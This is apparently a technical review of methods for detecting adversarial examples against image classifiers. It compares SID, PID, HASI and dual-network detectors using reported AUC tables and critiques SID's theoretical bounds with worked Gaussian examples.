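|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit 1/255 | 0.681 | 0.838 | 0.632 |
| PGD, limit 8/255 | 0.994 | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.855 | 0.936 | 0.901 |
| DeepFool | 0.868 | 0.922 | 0.923 |
| Square | 0.950 | 0.930 | 0.808 |
| Triangle | 0.977 | 0.931 | 0.935 |
| VNI-FGSM | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.629 |
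| Average of all ten settings | 0.876 | 0.824 | 0.776 |

The last three attacks don't use the target network's gradients. Square uses only the target's scores, Triangle uses only its labels, and VNI-FGSM generates its images on another network, here VGG13.

On the ordinary network, these results contradict the claim about small perturbations. SID beat feature squeezing easily on PGD at 8/255 but lost to it on PGD at 1/255, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. A shortage of training examples may explain part of the failure at 1/255, because that attack fooled the network on only 38% of the images, but it cannot explain the DeepFool result, because DeepFool fooled the network every time. The comparison also depends on the settings chosen for feature squeezing, and the PID paper tuned each rival for its best performance.

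SID's near-perfect AUC on the stronger PGD attack is surprising if the signal comes from inputs near the decision boundary. A simpler explanation is that the detector may be responding to the network's extreme confidence. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which tends to make the network very confident in the wrong class. Adversarial training makes networks less confident, and on the adversarially trained VGG19 the AUC for the same attack fell from 0.994 to 0.757.

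The last column of the table also helps in choosing between the closeness and curvature explanations. If SID worked by exposing curved regions, it should do worse on the adversarially trained network against every kind of attack. It did better against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which fits the closeness explanation. The Triangle result fits less well, because Triangle also looks for a small change but SID's AUC against it fell by four points.

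These comparisons are weakened by the fact that an attacker has to change an image more to fool a robust network, and the larger change may make the difference vector easier to recognise. Some of the falls may also come from a lack of data. With a limit of 1/255, PGD fooled the robust network on under 5% of the images it had classified correctly, or about 365 images. A 60% share gives only about 220 images for training the detector, with about 110 for testing it.

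Gao, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection*, tested SID on ResNet18. They trained it on attacks against that network and then presented it with adversarial images built on other networks. These are the average AUCs on CIFAR-10:

| Where the test images came from | SID | Mahalanobis | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protected network | 0.890 | 0.877 | 0.768 |
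| One other network, ordinary training | 0.797 | 0.803 | 0.712 |
| Two other networks together, ordinary training | 0.771 | 0.708 | 0.599 |
| One network, adversarial training | 0.580 | 0.604 | 0.573 |
| Two networks together, adversarial training | 0.548 | 0.484 | 0.509 |

SID's lead over the Mahalanobis detector on attacks against the protected network is only 1.3 points here, and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the Mahalanobis detector was ahead by 1.6. All three detectors were close to chance on images built with adversarially trained networks. Gao and colleagues blame the detectors' reliance on the protected network. The detectors train on attacks made against that network and take its activations or scores as input. SID uses only the final scores, but it still learns to recognize attacks from examples made against one network.

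Neither of these results is much evidence of how SID performs on large images. The PID paper left SID out of its ImageNet tests because training the dual classifier there takes too much computation, and it notes that the SID paper did not test on ImageNet either.

### Would any second network do?

PID drops the wavelet transform and the trained detector. Its suspicion score is one minus the confidence that a second, independently trained network assigns to the primal classifier's label. It sets its threshold using only natural examples and needs no adversarial examples for training.

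With ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, as the second network, PID averaged an AUC of 0.993 over the same ten settings in which SID averaged 0.876. PID also averaged 0.993 on the adversarially trained VGG19. SID's special boundary is therefore not necessary for detection. But the comparison doesn't show much about how well SID's design works for its size, because the transformer is far larger than VGG19 and was pretrained on ImageNet. The transformer labels 98.35% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 92.21% for the VGG19 it protects, and a more accurate classifier can catch many of a less accurate one's mistakes, whatever their boundaries look like.

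Some second networks do fail. In a preliminary test, the same authors took images that PGD had made VGG19 label as airplanes and showed them to four other networks. An ordinarily trained ResNet34 also assigned "airplane" a high probability, because attacks often transfer between convolutional networks with similar training. An adversarially trained ResNet34, the transformer and CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, gave it a low one. The second network has to differ in its training or its architecture, at least against a strong attack. These are the average AUCs on CIFAR-10 for the three that worked:

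| Second network | Ordinary VGG19 | Adversarially trained VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, adversarially trained | 0.951 | 0.928 |
| CLIP | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Results also depend on how the detector compares the two networks. The PID paper tried replacing its score with the total difference between the two lists of probabilities, which is closer to SID's difference vector. With this change, the transformer's average stayed at 0.990 on the ordinary VGG19 but dropped to 0.789 on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network is less confident even on natural images, so its probabilities differ from the transformer's even when the labels agree. SID's average of 0.776 on the same network may have a similar cause, although its trained detector could learn to allow for lower confidence.

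Results from an earlier detector suggest that two ordinary convolutional networks can be enough to detect adversarial examples if the attack stops early. In *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet50 separately on CIFAR-10. They combined the networks' class probabilities into one list of twenty numbers and passed it to a support vector machine, a standard two-class classifier. For each attacked image, they targeted one network at random and increased the perturbation only until that network made a mistake. The AUC was 0.93 for FGSM, JSMA and an iterative version of FGSM, and 0.91 for DeepFool.

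Those figures are similar to SID's in the later tests, even though Monteiro and colleagues did not try to design the second boundary. An image that has only just crossed one network's boundary will often still be on the correct side of another's, even when the two networks are alike. The ResNet34 that failed in the PID test was tested against PGD at 8/255, which pushes images much further. The scores of Monteiro and colleagues may be somewhat too high, however, because they took their images from the data on which both networks had trained, and two networks should agree about those images more often than about new ones.

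They also tested whether a detector trained on one attack could recognise others. On CIFAR-10, the detector trained on DeepFool generalised best. A detector trained on images with salt-and-pepper noise, in which random pixels turn black or white, did surprisingly well on DeepFool and JSMA. Since it was trained on random noise, it probably learned to recognise disagreement between the networks in general.

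### Transforms that keep every pixel

If transforming the input helps, the transform may not need to reduce the number of dimensions. In *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries*, Alam, Datta and colleagues (2022) train the second network on images cut into four or nine blocks and rearranged in a fixed random order. With four blocks, a CIFAR-10 image keeps all 3,072 of its pixel values. The detector flags an input when the two networks give it different labels.

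They explain the method with linear classifiers. Let w be the first classifier's weights and m its margin. The shortest attack moves the image by (m/‖w‖²)w, which brings it exactly to the boundary. Let T be the rearrangement, and let the second classifier have weights v and margin m₂. After correcting a small slip in the published calculation, where a length should be squared, the second classifier's margin after the attack is

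m₂ − m × (v · T(w)) / ‖w‖²

If v is perpendicular to T(w), the attack doesn't affect the second classifier. If v equals T(w) and the two margins started equal, the second margin also falls to zero and the attack transfers completely.

But rearranging the pixels does not by itself make v differ from T(w). A linear classifier trained on rearranged images can learn the same weights in their new positions, so that v = T(w) and the two boundaries coincide. The same is true of the first layer of any fully connected network. If the method makes the boundaries differ, it must be because convolutional networks use small filters that cover neighbouring pixels, and some pixels have new neighbours where the blocks meet. Each part of the object also appears in an unusual place. In the examples that Alam and colleagues show, the pixels that most affect the second network look quite different from those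 that most affect the first.

Their other method finds the weights with the most influence on the first network's output and restricts the corresponding weights when training a second network of the same design. It leaves the input unchanged. In both methods the first network supplies the label, so a less accurate second network doesn't lower the system's accuracy. It does cause more false alarms, which is why Alam and colleagues avoid cutting the image into sixteen blocks.

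A direct test of SID's transform would change only the second network's input. One version would receive the original image, another a rearranged image, and a third the 768 numbers from the wavelet transform. If all three did equally well, SID's results would come from having a second network of any kind. The two-network detectors described here used different architectures, attacks and ways of comparing scores, so their results cannot separate the effect of the transform from the effect of adding a second network.

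### Two networks with different tasks

Making the two networks more different does not always improve detection. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares two networks that a self-driving car might already run. One draws boxes around objects, and the other outlines their shapes. A box and an outline match if they overlap enough and have the same label. A low consistency score suggests an attack. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of boxes and the share of outlines that have a match. With 8 boxes, 10 outlines and 6 matches, the shares are 0.75 and 0.6 and the score is about 0.67.

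The tests covered 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 road scenes, using PGD attacks with 40 steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The detector's AUC was above 0.85 for every pair and above 0.95 for most. It did especially well on pairs that shared a similar backbone, the part of the network that extracts visual features, even though attacks transferred easily between them. In one pair with the same backbone, an attack on the network that draws boxes around objects cut the average precision of the network that outlines them from 19.8 to 1.5. The detector still worked because the two networks falsely detected different numbers and kinds of objects.

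An attack that fools two networks on CIFAR-10 escapes detection if both give the same one of nine wrong labels. In a road scene, the networks would have to agree on the position and label of many false objects. Similar networks also agree more on unaltered scenes, which reduces false alarms. A second network can therefore help detect attacks when the output is this detailed, even if the attack fools that network too.

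The second network still requires extra computation for every input unless the system already runs it. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) avoids this by looking for inconsistencies between the layers of a single network, and also needs no adversarial examples for training.

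## What the theorems about the second classifier prove

*Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain* supports SID's design with two theorems about classifiers much simpler than neural networks. Both assume that each class's inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. The first theorem covers affine classifiers, whose scores are weighted sums of the input values plus a constant. The second covers quadratic classifiers, whose scores also include squares and products of those values.

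Both theorems have the same form. Suppose the squared length of the difference vector is at most δ on every natural input in the dataset. Then, for any positive t, the theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the squared length is at least t + δ on an adversarial input. A detector that flagged every input for which the squared length was at least t + δ would raise no false alarms on that dataset, and its detection rate would be at least that bound.

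### The affine theorem

Let class k have mean μ_k and covariance matrix Σ_k, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the data, and let H be the transform in front of the dual classifier. The number η sets the size of the attack. If ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² ≤ δ for every natural x, the theorem's conclusion for an adversarial x′ is

P(‖f(x′) − g(x′)‖² ≥ t + δ) ≥ min over k of Q½(|C_k(½I − ηΣ⁻¹)μ_k|, √(t + δ)/s_k)

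where

- C_k = μ_kᵀ(Σ⁻¹ − Hᵀ(HΣHᵀ)⁻¹H)
- s_k = √(C_kΣ_kC_kᵀ)

and Q½ is the Marcum Q-function of order one half, explained below.

The formula fits linear discriminant analysis, a standard affine classifier whose score for class k is μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k. For that classifier, a bound of this kind follows in four steps:

1. The dual classifier applies the same rule to Hx. Subtracting its score for class k from the primal one gives C_kx − ½C_kμ_k.
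2. For natural inputs from class k, this difference is normal, with mean ½C_kμ_k and standard deviation s_k.
3. The attack moves every input in the class by −ηΣ⁻¹μ_k, the direction that lowers the class's score fastest. The mean becomes C_k(½I − ηΣ⁻¹)μ_k and the standard deviation stays the same.
4. The squared length of the difference vector is at least the square of any one entry. The chance that the entry for class k is at least √(t + δ) in size is therefore a lower bound, and the minimum over k covers every class.

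The third step describes a much simpler attack than the ones in the experiments. Every input in a class moves by the same amount in the same direction, whether or not its label changes, so some of the theorem's "adversarial" inputs still have the right label.

The condition that the classifiers agree within δ on natural inputs only sets the threshold, and the four steps hold for any positive number in place of t + δ. The condition cannot hold for a whole Gaussian class unless C_k is zero, because the difference between the classifiers otherwise has no upper limit. It can hold for a finite sample, but the δ required tends to grow with the sample size.

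### The Marcum Q-function and a missing division

Q½(α, β) is the probability that a normal variable with mean α and standard deviation 1 lies at least β away from zero, on either side. Kapinas, Mihos and Karagiannidis (2007), in *On the Monotonicity of the Generalized Marcum and Nuttall Q-Functions*, give it as

Q½(α, β) = Q(β + α) + Q(β − α)

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. For example, Q½(1, 2) = Q(3) + Q(1), or about 16%. Engineers have long used functions of this family to calculate how often a radar will detect a target.

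For a variable with mean m and standard deviation s, both m and the threshold must be divided by s before they go into the function, but the printed theorem divides only the threshold. Sun, Baricz and Zhou (2010), in *On the monotonicity, log-concavity and tight bounds of the generalized Marcum*, build the function from normal variables with unit variance, so the first argument should be |C_k(½I − ηΣ⁻¹)μ_k|/s_k. Without that division, the formula can imply near-certain detection when the true detection rate is close to zero, as a variant of the example below shows.

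### Why the transform must lose information

If H is invertible, then

Hᵀ(HΣHᵀ)⁻¹H = Hᵀ(Hᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹H⁻¹H = Σ⁻¹

and C_k is zero for every class. The threshold divided by s_k then goes to infinity and the bound falls to zero. As with Alam and colleagues' rearranged pixels, an affine classifier trained on the transformed data can undo the transform and give every input the same score as before. The two classifiers then agree on adversarial inputs as well as natural ones. The SID paper takes this as a reason to use a transform that reduces the number of dimensions.

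For C_k to be nonzero, the transform must discard values that help the primal classifier distinguish the classes. If it discards only values that the classifier doesn't use, C_k is still zero, even though the transform reduces the dimensions.

### A two-dimensional example

The following example is not from the SID paper. Two equally common classes have distributions N(μ, I) and N(−μ, I), where μ = (a, 2). Within each class, the two input values, x₁ and x₂, vary independently with standard deviation 1, so their covariance Σ is I. The transform keeps x₁ and discards x₂.

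For the first class, the two scores are

- primal: f₁ = ax₁ + 2x₂ − (a² + 4)/2
- dual: g₁ = ax₁ − a²/2

and their difference is 2x₂ − 2. On natural inputs from the first class, x₂ averages 2, so the difference has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The value of a cancels out.

The attack shifts these inputs by −ημ, which lowers x₂ by 2η and changes the mean difference to 2 − 4η. At η = 1, the centre of the class reaches the boundary and half of the shifted inputs cross it. The table compares shifted inputs with natural inputs from the first class. A lower signed difference counts as more suspicious, as does a larger value of either measure of size.

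| η | Mean difference | AUC, signed difference | AUC, size of the difference | AUC, length of the whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 2 | −6 | 0.998 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

At η = 1, the mean difference has moved from 2 to −2. The sign of the difference separates the two groups well, but its size has the same distribution in both, so it can't separate them. At η = 0.5, the differences are smaller in size for the shifted inputs than for the natural ones, and at η = 2 they are larger.

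The last column includes the entry for the second class, which is −2x₂ − 2. The squared length of the whole vector is 8x₂² + 8, so it depends only on how far x₂ is from zero. Natural inputs cluster around x₂ = 2 or x₂ = −2, depending on their class, and at η = 1 the shifted inputs cluster around 0. The shifted inputs therefore tend to have shorter difference vectors than natural ones, while the theorem's threshold flags longer vectors. A detector trained on both entries could learn to flag values of x₂ near 0. SID's trained detector receives the whole vector, so it can use patterns like this one, which a fixed threshold on length would miss.

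In the bottom row of the table, where η = 2, the attack has moved the first class exactly onto the second, so no detector can tell the shifted inputs from natural inputs of the second class. The signed difference gets an AUC of 0.998 there only because the comparison leaves out the second class.

The two decision boundaries in this example are the straight lines ax₁ + 2x₂ = 0 and x₁ = 0, so neither has a curved region for the dual classifier to change. The attack still alters the difference vector because it moves x₂, which affects only the primal classifier. An attack that moved only x₁ would leave the difference vector unchanged. All affine classifiers have flat boundaries, so the first theorem cannot test the curvature explanation.

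The two classifiers can still agree on the label when the scores change. With a = 2 and η = 2, the primal classifier mislabels 99.8% of the shifted inputs and the dual classifier mislabels 97.7%, so they nearly always make the same mistake.

SID aims for its two classifiers to agree on natural inputs and disagree on adversarial ones, but these aims conflict in this example. The dual classifier helps detect attacks only to the extent that it has lost information about the natural classes. With a = 2, the primal classifier mislabels 0.23% of natural inputs and the dual classifier 2.3%. If μ is (2, 0.5) instead, the discarded value matters less and the error rates are nearly equal, at 2.0% and 2.3%, but the AUC of the signed difference at η = 1 drops from 0.92 to 0.64.

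Changing μ to (a, 10) shows why the missing division matters. The squared length of the difference vector becomes 200x₂² + 5,000. If the most extreme natural input in the sample has x₂ = 13, three standard deviations above its class mean, then δ = 38,800. At η = 1 and t = 0.6δ, the printed formula gives Q½(50, 24.9), or practically 100%. But the shifted inputs have x₂ near 0 and would reach the threshold only if |x₂| were at least about 17, which practically never happens. With the division, the formula gives Q½(5, 24.9), or practically zero.

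### Larger perturbations

The SID paper argues that a larger perturbation raises the bound and so makes the dual classifier more precise. Sun and colleagues prove one step of this reasoning, that the Marcum Q-function rises with its first argument. But the first argument does not always rise with η. In the example, it is proportional to |2 − 4η|, which falls to zero at η = 0.5 and returns to its starting value only at η = 1.

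The same happens for any affine classifier of this type when Σ is the identity matrix, because ½I − ηΣ⁻¹ is then (½ − η)I. The classifiers' scores differ before any attack, and a small attack first cancels that difference, so the bound exceeds its value at η = 0 only when η is above 1. In the two-class example, a typical input reaches the boundary before then. Attacks such as DeepFool stop just past the boundary, so the theorem gives little support where, according to the closeness explanation, the signal should be strongest.

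### The quadratic theorem

The second theorem keeps the same condition and replaces the bound with

min over k of {1 − P(√(δ + t); λ_k) + P(−√(δ + t); λ_k)}

Here P(z; λ_k) is the probability that a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables is at most z. The weights λ_k are the nonzero eigenvalues of

Σ̂_k^½ (Σ_k⁻¹ − Hᵀ(HΣ_kHᵀ)⁻¹H) Σ̂_k^½

with Σ̂_k = (I + ηΣ_k⁻¹)Σ_k(I + ηΣ_k⁻¹)ᵀ, the covariance of the inputs after the attack. None of the weights can be negative, so the sum is never below zero and the last term of the bound is always zero. As in the affine case, an invertible H turns the matrix into zero and empties the bound.

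The formula for Σ̂_k implies an attack that pushes each input away from the mean of its own class. Such an attack also lowers that class's score, but it doesn't target any other class.

The simplest case has p input values with unit variance and a transform that keeps a quarter of them. There are then 3p/4 weights, all equal to (1 + η)². With 256 values, the weighted sum averages 192 for natural inputs, with a standard deviation of about 20. At η = 0.5 it averages 432, with a standard deviation of about 44. In this case a larger perturbation does raise the bound from the start, as the paper claims.

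The theorem does not depend on curvature either, although quadratic classifiers can have curved boundaries. When all classes have the same covariance, the squared terms cancel as one class's score is subtracted from another's, so the boundary is flat, but the bound can still be well above zero.

It can even be above zero when the two classifiers have the same boundary. Let the class means be (a, 0) and (−a, 0), with unit variances, and let the transform again discard x₂. The scores, apart from constants, are

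- primal: −(x₁ ∓ a)² − x₂²
- dual: −(x₁ ∓ a)²

Both classifiers divide the classes at x₁ = 0 and agree on the label of every input, but the difference vector is (−x₂², −x₂²). At η = 1 the attack doubles x₂ and makes both entries four times as large, so the length of the vector separates natural from attacked inputs with an AUC of 0.70. That length measures how unusual the discarded value, x₂, is, so the test is closer to a density estimate than to a test of boundary sensitivity. With a = 3, about 93% of the attacked inputs keep their correct label.

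### The simulation and the check on VGG

The SID paper illustrates the affine bound on random Gaussian data with ten classes, 256 dimensions, 100 examples per class and η = 0.5. The bound stayed above 0.95 as t rose to 0.6δ. The paper concludes that the dual classifier closely approximates the solution to SID's optimisation problem when ξ, the required squared difference on adversarial inputs, is set to 1.6δ. It reports a similar curve for the quadratic bound.

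The curve plots the theorem's formula, not the share of attacked points whose differences exceeded the threshold. With the division included, a bound of 0.95 at t = 0.6δ is hard to reach, because the attack would have to push the average difference for every class beyond 1.26 times √δ, plus about 1.6 standard deviations. If Σ were the identity matrix, η = 0.5 would be the worst possible choice, because the first argument would be zero. So the simulated data must have had a different covariance, or the plotted values may have come from the formula without the division. Counting the attacked points above the threshold would settle this.

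The theorems concern only whether the dual classifier meets the constraint on adversarial inputs, so even a high bound would not show that it is close to optimal. SID's problem also requires the differences on natural inputs to be as small as possible, and the theorems don't compare the dual classifier with any alternative.

For deep networks, the paper provides an experiment instead of a proof. While training a dual classifier for a VGG network on CIFAR-10, it tracked both sides of the optimisation problem on 500 test images and their DeepFool versions. The value fell to 5.95 for natural images and was 7.11 for adversarial images.

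The two numbers are more likely to be averages than extremes, even though the problem in its exact form minimises the largest squared difference on natural inputs. If they were extremes, no natural image would exceed 5.95 and no adversarial one would fall below 7.11, so a threshold of 6.5 would separate them perfectly. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, in which the trained detector reached a high but imperfect AUC of 0.983 on DeepFool examples for VGG19.

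If they are averages, their meaning depends on how much individual images vary. For example, if both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a gap of 1.16 gives an AUC of 0.997 when that standard deviation is 0.3, but only 0.61 when it is 3.

The paper also plots the difference vectors of 300 correctly classified images and their DeepFool versions with t-SNE, a method that draws similar vectors close together in two dimensions. The two groups are largely separate. That separation supports using the whole vector as input to a detector, but it doesn't show that adversarial vectors are longer, which is what the theorems are about.

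### What is missing for deep networks

In the theorems, the class means and covariances fully determine both classifiers. A deep network's scores also depend on its architecture, its random starting weights and how it is trained. Two networks can therefore differ without any transform, as they do in *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, so the argument against invertible transforms does not apply to deep networks that differ in these ways.

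Because it is flexible, a second deep network could also match the first on every natural image and make the same mistakes on adversarial ones. The affine theorem rules this out when C_k is large enough, because a fixed formula determines how the dual classifier uses the remaining information. A deep network has no such formula and may learn the same vulnerable patterns from the 768 numbers that SID's transform keeps.

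One could still test the mechanism behind the affine theorem on a deep network. SID's transform discards three quarters of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so about 75% of the squared length of random noise would lie in the discarded dimensions. One could measure this share for DeepFool and PGD perturbations, then remove that part of each perturbation and check whether the primal classifier recovers the right label. This would show how much these attacks rely on information that the dual classifier never receives.

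## Adversarial inputs that keep their label and natural inputs that lose it

Label changes separate adversarial from natural inputs best when the attack stops just past the decision boundary and the classifier labels every natural test input correctly. A deployed classifier may also receive adversarial examples that it mislabels with high confidence, adversarial examples that fool many networks at once, and natural inputs that it mislabels.

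### Confident mistakes

An attacker can keep changing an image after its label has flipped. With the Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 40, the wrong class leads by a margin of about 40 points. Suppose random changes to the weights typically shift an image's margin by 12 points. By the approximate formula for the chance of a label change, an adversarial example with a margin of 4 would change label 37% of the time, one with a margin of 40 about 0.04% of the time, and a natural image with a margin of 12 16% of the time. Ranking inputs by how often their labels change would therefore rate the natural image as more likely to be adversarial than the example with a margin of 40.

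High-confidence attacks can defeat these detectors even when the image barely changes. On ImageNet, Bahat and colleagues raised the attack's confidence margin, κ, from 0 to 8. Dropout became much worse at detecting the attacks, and so did a simpler test that flags inputs whose top class has a low probability. The perturbations stayed about the same size, so the larger margin must have caused most of this decline. The horizontal-flip test kept an AUC close to 1.

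One remedy is to change the network more when it is more confident. *HASI* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) runs each image through the network once as usual and again with some of the weights dropped as noise, then adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of class probabilities. If the total is neither clearly low nor clearly high, it repeats the noisy pass and averages the results. With a fixed noise level of 10%, the totals for 1,000 natural and adversarial images had almost the same distribution, and even 90% noise did not separate them cleanly. The separation improved when the noise level rose with the network's confidence in its first answer.

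The next table gives detection rates for Carlini–Wagner attacks on two ImageNet networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. The attacks targeted either the most likely wrong class or the least likely one. The false positive rate was 6% for both HASI and feature squeezing, except for feature squeezing on ResNet50, where it was 3%.

| Network | κ | HASI, likeliest wrong class | HASI, least likely class | Feature squeezing, likeliest wrong class | Feature squeezing, least likely class |
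|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 10 | 91% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| VGG16 | 70 | 84% | 96% | 6% | 9% |
| ResNet50 | 30 | 100% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| ResNet50 | 140 | 89% | 98% | 48% | 67% |

Higher-confidence attacks lowered HASI's detection rate by 2 to 11 points, while feature squeezing nearly stopped working on VGG16. So random changes to a network can expose confident attacks if the changes are large enough.

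The formula suggests why scaling the noise helps. If the noise level σ is a constant c times the margin m, the chance of a label change becomes

Φ(−m / (cm‖∇_θ m‖)) = Φ(−1 / (c‖∇_θ m‖))

The margin cancels out, leaving only the gradient with respect to the weights. HASI's success on confident attacks would then mean that the margins of these adversarial images are more sensitive to the weights than the margins of natural images. This account is rough because dropping many weights is far from a small Gaussian change. HASI also scales the noise with the top probability, which levels off near 100% while the margin keeps growing. With two classes, a margin of 5 gives a probability of 99.3% and a margin of 10 gives 99.995%. Scaling the noise with the margin might therefore work better against extreme values of κ.

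Confident attacks are also hard for some detectors that don't modify the network. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested LID, an alternative to SID, on Carlini–Wagner examples for CIFAR-10. Even though they trained and tested each detector on the same attack and the same κ, the detection rate fell from 89% at κ = 0 to 65% at κ = 10 and 40% at κ = 40. A single detector trained on all five values of κ did worse, catching only 45% of the examples at κ = 0, compared with 89% for the detector trained on that value alone.

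*SafetyNet* (2017) reports the opposite for a detector that looks for abnormal activation patterns. Confident mistakes tended to produce more abnormal patterns, so they were easier to catch than hesitant ones. The two results come from different measurements of a network's activations, and together they show that confidence has no fixed effect on detection. *SafetyNet* also proposes rejecting inputs the classifier is unsure about, which covers the cases its detector tends to miss.

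### Large FGSM changes

A large FGSM perturbation can also push an image well past the boundary, but it alters every pixel by the full amount, which leaves traces that other detectors can detect. The Carlini–Wagner attack, even at a high κ, still minimizes the change needed to reach the required margin.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain* reports detection AUCs for VGG19 on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis detector scored 0.998 on FGSM but only 0.788 on Carlini–Wagner, and LID scored 0.969 on FGSM and 0.737 on Carlini–Wagner. SID did better on Carlini–Wagner (0.956) than on FGSM (0.849).

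The paper also tests FGSM perturbations of different sizes on SVHN. SID was the best of the four detectors up to a size of 0.41, then fell behind LID and the Mahalanobis detector. Above 3.68, all four were almost perfect. The paper argues that such large distortions hardly count as successful attacks. A defender who expects large, crude perturbations has little need for boundary sensitivity, because the distortion is easy to detect without it. This doesn't apply to high-confidence Carlini–Wagner examples, which Lu and colleagues' LID detectors mostly missed.

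### Adversarial examples that transfer

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a network the attacker did not use to make it. Transfer counts against the claim that adversarial labels are fragile. A second network trained from different random starting weights ends up with nearly all its weights different from the first network's, which is a much bigger change than inverting 40 neurons. If the second network makes the same mistake, the mistake does not depend on exactly where the first network's boundary lies, so the cause must be something both networks learned from the data.

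Transfer and confidence are linked. Lu and colleagues made adversarial images on one network and showed them to another of similar accuracy. They also used EAD, a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack that penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes as well as their L2 size. The table gives the share of images that the second network mislabelled:

| κ | Carlini–Wagner, MNIST | EAD, MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, CIFAR-10 | EAD, CIFAR-10 |
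|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 4% | 6% |
| 20 | 42% | 71% | 9% | 18% |
| 40 | 95% | 98% | 16% | 31% |

At κ = 0, the second network corrected nearly every mistake, as the closeness explanation predicts. At κ = 40, it corrected almost none on MNIST but still most on CIFAR-10. LID flagged only 36% of the transferred Carlini–Wagner images on MNIST at κ = 40, and 18% on CIFAR-10.

A detector that compares labels misses an attack only if both networks choose the same wrong class. Alam and colleagues measured how often this happens on CIFAR-10, using images that both networks labelled correctly before the attack:

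| Second network | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, different random start | 14% | 35% | 38% | 64% |
| Trained on rearranged images | 19% | 26% | 28% | 32% |
| Most influential weights restricted | 14% | 31% | 34% | 33% |

The 64% is surprising because Alam and colleagues set κ to only 0.2, which should leave the images very close to the first network's boundary. Lu and colleagues found a transfer rate of 4% at κ = 0. Alam and colleagues' two networks share a design, so their boundaries should be more alike, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The BIM and PGD figures are easier to explain because both attacks continue well past the boundary.

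The SID paper argues that attacks transfer between architectures because networks trained on the same kind of input tend to develop similar boundaries, especially in the curved regions. To address this problem, it trains the second network on wavelet-transformed images so that the curved regions differ. The paper supports this premise with earlier work but does not measure it.

Alam and colleagues' table is a partial test of that answer, with rearranged blocks instead of wavelets. Transforming the input halved the rate of shared mistakes for Carlini–Wagner and cut it by about a quarter for BIM and PGD, but raised it slightly for FGSM. The effect was much stronger on MNIST, where the rate for PGD fell from 71% to 24%. These results give the answer some support, but restricting the first network's most influential weights did almost as well against Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10 without any transform.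 At least a quarter of the BIM and PGD images also still produced the same wrong label on the transformed network, which the attacker had not tried to fool.

The transformed network also raises many false alarms. Alam and colleagues report false positive rates of 26% to 31% on CIFAR-10. These rates do not quite fit their other results, because the two networks label 92.0% and 86.6% of test images correctly and so can disagree on at most 21.4% of the full test set. The rates must come from other images or another version of the second network.

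One explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks is that the networks' vulnerable regions overlap. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) argue that adversarial examples fill large connected regions, and that two networks' regions are more likely to overlap if they extend in many independent directions. Two random planes in three-dimensional space, for example, are far more likely to meet than two random lines. The team estimated the number of directions by looking for perpendicular perturbations that each fool a network, and measured transfer on MNIST and a malware dataset. They also describe tasks where transfer fails, so adversarial examples don't always transfer between two accurate networks that are both vulnerable.

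Paiton and colleagues doubt those estimates because the method clips pixel values to their allowed range. For two black pixels, each with a value of 0, the changes (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3) are perpendicular. But a pixel cannot go below 0, so clipping turns the second change into (0.3, 0), which is only 45 degrees from the first. This happens often in MNIST images because they are mostly black. When Paiton and colleagues applied the method to 100 of them, no pair of directions remained exactly perpendicular. The earlier counts may therefore treat overlapping directions as independent.

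This criticism affects the estimated size of the shared regions but not the measured transfer rates, which come from testing the finished images on a second network. Paiton and colleagues' own search, which keeps the directions perpendicular and within the pixel limits, also finds large vulnerable regions, but they did not test whether different networks share them.

### Natural inputs that change label

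Natural images that a model mislabels can change label under mutation about as often as adversarial examples do. Wang and colleagues ran their mutated models on 951 CIFAR-10 test images that GoogLeNet mislabels, about as many as it gets wrong in the whole test set. With 0.5% of neurons inverted, these images had an average label change rate of 32%, compared with 5% for correctly labelled images, 28% for FGSM examples and 34% for Carlini–Wagner examples. On MNIST, with 5% of neurons inverted, mislabelled digits averaged 33%, above the 28% for Carlini–Wagner examples.

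Wang and colleagues suggest that natural images the model mislabels lie near the decision boundary, as many adversarial examples do. This fits the formula, which applies to both natural and adversarial inputs. No threshold on the label change rate could separate these images from FGSM examples, because a threshold low enough to flag most of the FGSM examples would also flag most of the mislabelled images.

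The main tests avoid this difficulty through their choice of natural inputs. Wang and colleagues count test images that the classifier mislabels as adversarial, and their average detection rate of 90.6% on CIFAR-10 includes them. The SID paper excludes natural images that the primal classifier mislabels from both training and testing. Both choices make natural inputs look more stable than they would be in use, where nobody knows in advance which labels are right.

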